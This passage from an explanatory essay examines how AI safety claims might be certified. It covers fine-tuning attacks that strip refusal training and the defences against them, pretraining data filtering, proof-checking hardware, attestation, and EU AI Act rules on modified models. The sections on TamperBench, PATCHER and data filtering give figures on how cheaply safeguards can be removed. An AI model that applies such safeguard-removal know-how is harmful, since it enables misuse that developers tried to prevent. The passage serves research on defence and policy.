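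Once the surrounding software is removed, only the safeguards in the weights remain. Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further on new examples) can remove this refusal behavior.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. It scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (no useful help) to 1 (specific and convincing help). An attack counted only if the model lost at most 10% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that has lost its knowledge is of little use to a criminal.

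Every model reached a score above 0.74. In a smaller experiment, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.86 and 0.93 after fine-tuning on just 64 harmful examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, so a business that adapts a model for its customers can accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

Some developers try to make refusals harder to remove. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a method called PATCHER. It simulates a long fine-tuning attack, records the total change $\delta$ that the attack makes to the weights $\theta$, and then trains the model to minimise

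$$\alpha\, L(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta)$$

Here $L$ measures how far the model is from giving safe answers, and $\alpha$ sets how much the attacked version counts. The model thus learns to stay safe even after someone pushes its weights in the attacker's direction. PATCHER saves time by reusing each $\delta$ for many training steps.

PATCHER's benefit depends heavily on the attacker's data. After a model with 1.5 billion parameters was fine-tuned on one harmful dataset, 56.0% of attacks succeeded if the model had received ordinary safety training and 18.2% if it had received PATCHER. An attacker who has the weights can also try another dataset, for which the success rates were 76.1% and 71.4%.

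Hossain and colleagues tested seven other defences and found that none withstood their full set of attacks. One of them, TAR, lowered the worst score for a published model by 0.12, but that model's score on the knowledge test was only about 0.18, compared with 0.45 without the defence. They also cite a review of the field, which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent testers put the best result at several hundred. (In one step, the training program updates the weights once, using a small batch of examples.)

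These defences may still help a company that hosts a model and lets customers fine-tune it. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, a well-tuned defence lowered one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. The company can enforce such limits as long as it doesn't publish the weights.

### Models that never learned the dangerous material

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for knowledge related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

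The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on dangerous biology, more than ten times as much as the same team's models with safeguards added after training. Filtering didn't harm their unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying such information in the prompt.

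Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the ten thousand steps needed to undo this safeguard would cost less than $100 to run, if the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. They ran a similar experiment on models trained on proteins instead of text, with all viral proteins left out. Fine-tuning their largest, 3-billion-parameter model on the missing proteins restored the lost performance in 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a graphics processor common in data centres, at a cost of $47 to $79.

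*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) more optimistically describes putting the removed material back as "still quite expensive for an adversary". The dollar figures suggest that it isn't expensive for models of this size. An adversary would probably find it harder to collect the data and know what to do with it than to pay for the computing time.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and, every 50 training steps, also trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed text. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to make the 1-billion-parameter model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from about 3-fold in the smallest model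 to 20-fold in the largest.

This is a big relative improvement on a very small number. An H100 would take less than a minute to train on 2.09 million tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

| Safeguard | Model | What was enough to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | 70 billion parameters | Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples |
| Tamper-resistant training | Various | Several hundred steps for the best defences, according to independent testers |
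| Filtered training data | 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 10,000 steps, for less than $100 |
| Filtered protein data | 3 billion parameters | 12–20 hours on one H100 |
| Filtering plus suppression | 1 billion parameters | 2.09 million tokens |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the experiments used different subjects and different tests of success. But they suggest what a developer can truthfully certify about weights that other people hold. Safes are rated by how many minutes they withstood an expert with specified tools. A model's certificate could likewise state how much data, computing time and money a named team needed to remove its safeguards. It should include a date, because a better attack may appear the next month.

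### Hardware that runs only proved programs

If recipients can change every file, the remaining option is to restrict what their machines will run. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful chips should run only programs that come with a proof that they obey certain rules. This extends Necula's proof-carrying code from individual recipients to a global industry standard. Sensors in the chip would detect tampering and erase its cryptographic keys. Someone could then download a model's weights but find no powerful computer that would run them without the required safeguards.

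The proposal's main strength is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker written in only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an AI system they don't trust write both a program and its proof, because even a superintelligent system can't prove something false if the checker is sound.

They also argue that any computer has a finite number of possible states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable attacker may find. This is right for a completely modelled machine, but it doesn't help when an attacker uses something the model left out, as with the circuit boards that made protected memory ignore selected writes.

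Tegmark and Omohundro expect the programs with proofs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. AI would discover useful algorithms, and people or other AI systems would turn them into code. This would avoid having to prove things about billions of weights, but nobody has yet shown how to do it for a large language model.

### Whether such proofs can reach the physical world

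Critics of the proposal object that proofs cover symbols rather than the physical world. Formal tools checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but no proof covered the landing itself. Many of the dangers people worry about have no adequate model on which to base a proof. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make anything harmful would require knowing what every possible sequence does in a human body, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered only one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

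Critics also ask how anyone would know that a machine is the one the proof describes. Checking could require taking the machine apart, and a chatbot's users never see it. Physical attacks in 2025 and 2026 have strengthened this objection, since some made unprotected or altered systems pass remote checks.

Omohundro has replied that the rules can be much narrower. A DNA synthesiser could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a biosafety committee. The proof would then cover the signature check, while the committee would judge which sequences are harmful. Omohundro has also described the main goal as protecting computers and infrastructure from attacks by AI, a goal that doesn't require proving that an AI system itself behaves well.

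In another reply, he compares AI with bridges. Engineers build safe bridges by following tested design rules, and a computer could prove that a design follows them. But these rules work because the engineers want the bridge to stand. An adversary might well find a design that follows every rule and still collapses.

Other supporters would accept a proof that the probability of harm is below some limit. The critics consider this too weak unless the limit is close to zero, because an attacker will search for the rare case that fails.

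Since this debate, AI has made proofs about software much easier to produce, which favours Tegmark and Omohundro. But the critics had mostly expected this progress. Their main doubts were about modelling the physical world and defining harm, and easier proofs about software don't resolve either.

The narrower proposal therefore seems sound for a synthesiser that requires signatures or a lock that requires a code, but much less promising for a rule like "this model never helps anyone make a weapon".

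### Certifying only hosted systems, or only exact files

Some people would certify an AI system only while its developer hosts it. A host can keep the filters in place, watch for misuse, fix a flaw within hours and cut off a dangerous customer, but nobody can recall published weights. On this view, any promise about how a published model will behave in use is misleading.

Hosting has its own weaknesses. The host can change the model without telling anyone, so customers need audits or attestation to know what they are using. Someone may also steal the weights. Maiwald and colleagues warn that open-weight models can offer similar abilities a few months later, in which case hosting only delays misuse.

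Others would certify only exact files. Anyone can compare a file's hash with the certified one without trusting the developer or the person who runs the system. The certificate doesn't cover changed copies, so changing one can't make it false. However, a buyer may not learn much from it about the risk they care about, and it does nothing to prevent misuse.

| | Proof-checking hardware | Hosted systems | Exact files |
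|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with hardware | The chip must resist its owner | Customers must trust the host and its staff | The certificate makes no claim about the machine |
| Defining harm | Someone must write precise rules that the chip can check | The host can judge individual cases and update its filters | The certificate lists theorems and test results, and the buyer decides |
| Cost | New chips and a worldwide standard | Constant monitoring, and less privacy for customers | Little for the issuer, but others bear the risk of misuse |

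Proof-checking hardware would be a good choice if chips could resist tampering by their owners and people could define harm precisely, but neither seems true enough to rely on at present. Hosting is the only one of these options that gives the developer continuing control today, which matters if a single misuse could kill many people. For less dangerous models, a certificate for an exact file is useful and much easier to keep accurate.

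### Which remote checks exist today

A developer can try to keep some control over weights on another company's machines by sending them encrypted. The developer's server releases the key only after attestation shows that the approved software, including its filters and permission checks, is running in a protected virtual machine with a graphics processor that also supports protection. The hardware is already on sale, and cloud companies rent it out. If the protection works, the recipient can't use the weights without the permission checks, so a theorem like the one about PocketFlow would apply to every use of them. But a recipient with physical access may be able to defeat the protection with cheap equipment. That would be worse than leaking a door code, which the maker can replace, because the developer could never regain control of the extracted weights or any copies made from them.

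An operator may also want to prove which model produced an answer. The developer first publishes the hash $h$ of the weights. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the operator then proves

$$\exists W:\quad H(W) = h \ \wedge\ N_W(x) = y$$

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a network whose weights $W$ match a published hash gives a particular answer, without revealing $W$. Such proofs are practical for small networks. For large language models they exist as research systems, and they take far more computation than producing the answer does. In 2024, one such system, zkLLM, needed up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

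Recomputing a random sample of answers on a trusted machine takes less computation, but it requires identical arithmetic or an agreed margin for rounding. Either method shows only where the checked answers came from, so the operator could still run a different model for other customers.

Governments might want similar checks for an international agreement, for instance one that limits how large a model anyone may train. Proposals combine several layers, so that a government would have to defeat all of them to cheat:

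- Security features in AI chips report what the chips are running.
- Separate devices monitor the chips or the cables between them, and inspectors recompute some of the recorded work.
- Inspectors visit data centres and interview staff, and whistleblowers have a protected way to report violations.

If the layers are independent and layer $i$ misses a violation with probability $p_i$, all of them miss it with probability $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k$. Three such layers that each miss 30% of violations would together miss 2.7%. But a government that controls the building, the chips and the staff may be able to defeat several layers at once, so the real miss rate could be much higher.

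Chips with attestation exist, and inspectors have long experience with other kinds of arms control. Monitoring devices that both sides could trust still need development, and no international agreement on AI combines all three.

Such a system would be designed to find large data centres and would be very unlikely to detect someone removing a small model's safeguards on a single graphics processor.

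### When EU law treats a modified model as new

The European Union's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models duties such as documenting how the models were trained. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The law therefore has to define when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too.

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines with a simple test based on computation:

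$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who uses more than a third of the original model's training computation to modify it counts as the provider of the modified model. Their duties mainly concern the modification. If they can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models in the most capable class and a third of $10^{23}$ for others. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently reach the threshold.

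Removing safeguards takes far less training than the one-third threshold. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, and the strongest fine-tuning attack used about 0.3 billion, or 0.06% as many. An attacker would have to train about 600 times longer to reach the threshold. Their models are probably too small for these duties to apply, but the proportion could well be similar for a larger model. Someone could therefore remove a model's safeguards without becoming the provider of a new model, though other laws may still punish what they do with it.

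The guidelines also count a model as the same model after its provider trains it further, even though every update produces a file with a new hash. For both reasons, a technical certificate shouldn't use the legal definition of "the same model".

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are a better guide. Under these rules, a modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't anticipate it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Anyone who makes a substantial modification becomes the system's provider, and the system needs a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider described and had assessed in advance don't count as substantial.

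The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for some systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission can also revise the one-third test without a new law, so a company should check the current version before relying on it.

### A certificate for the door assistant

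The lock's maker could issue a certificate with separate entries for the panel's software and the weights, because different changes invalidate them. The theorem about the software would be

$$\forall a, x, i:\quad e_i = \text{open} \;\Rightarrow\; \exists j < i:\ e_j = \text{match} \,\wedge\, \forall k\ (j<k<i):\ e_k \ne \text{open}$$

where $a$ is any sequence of actions that the assistant requests, $x$ is any sequence of codes that visitors type, and $e_i$ is what the software does at step $i$. The latch opens only after a matching code, and each match opens it at most once.

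The names and figures in this example are invented:

| | Panel software | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| File | `panel-2.1.bin`, with its full SHA-256 hash | `assistant-7b-int8`, with its full SHA-256 hash |
| Claim | The theorem above | The assistant refused 1,960 of 2,000 requests for help with burglary |
| Evidence | A proof about the file's bytes, a list of its axioms and the result of a second proof checker | The test questions, the answers and the date |
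| Model and assumptions | The named processor model; only this program can operate the latch; nobody has altered the device | The listed instructions, tools, number format and serving software |
| Known weakness | The assistant may persuade a resident to open the door | An outside team removed the refusals for $40 |
| Permitted changes | Any weights, instructions or conversation | None to the file; customers may change the assistant's name and greeting, which the tests varied |
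| Lapses if | Any byte of the program changes, the processor changes, something else can operate the latch, or someone finds an error in the processor model or the proof checkers | Anyone fine-tunes or quantizes the model, adds an adapter or gives it a new tool; otherwise after 12 months, or sooner if a new attack makes the results out of date |

If a housing company fine-tunes the assistant to speak Welsh, the test results no longer apply, and someone has to repeat the tests in both languages. The theorem about the latch still holds because it covers every action that any model could request.

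If the maker patches the panel software instead, the theorem needs a new proof. The test results for the weights remain valid as long as the patch doesn't change the assistant's instructions, tools or arithmetic.

If a burglar copies the weights to a laptop and fine-tunes them, the copy may give advice on picking locks. The certificate doesn't cover that copy, and the maker can't switch it off. The assistant at the building still can't open the door without a matching code.
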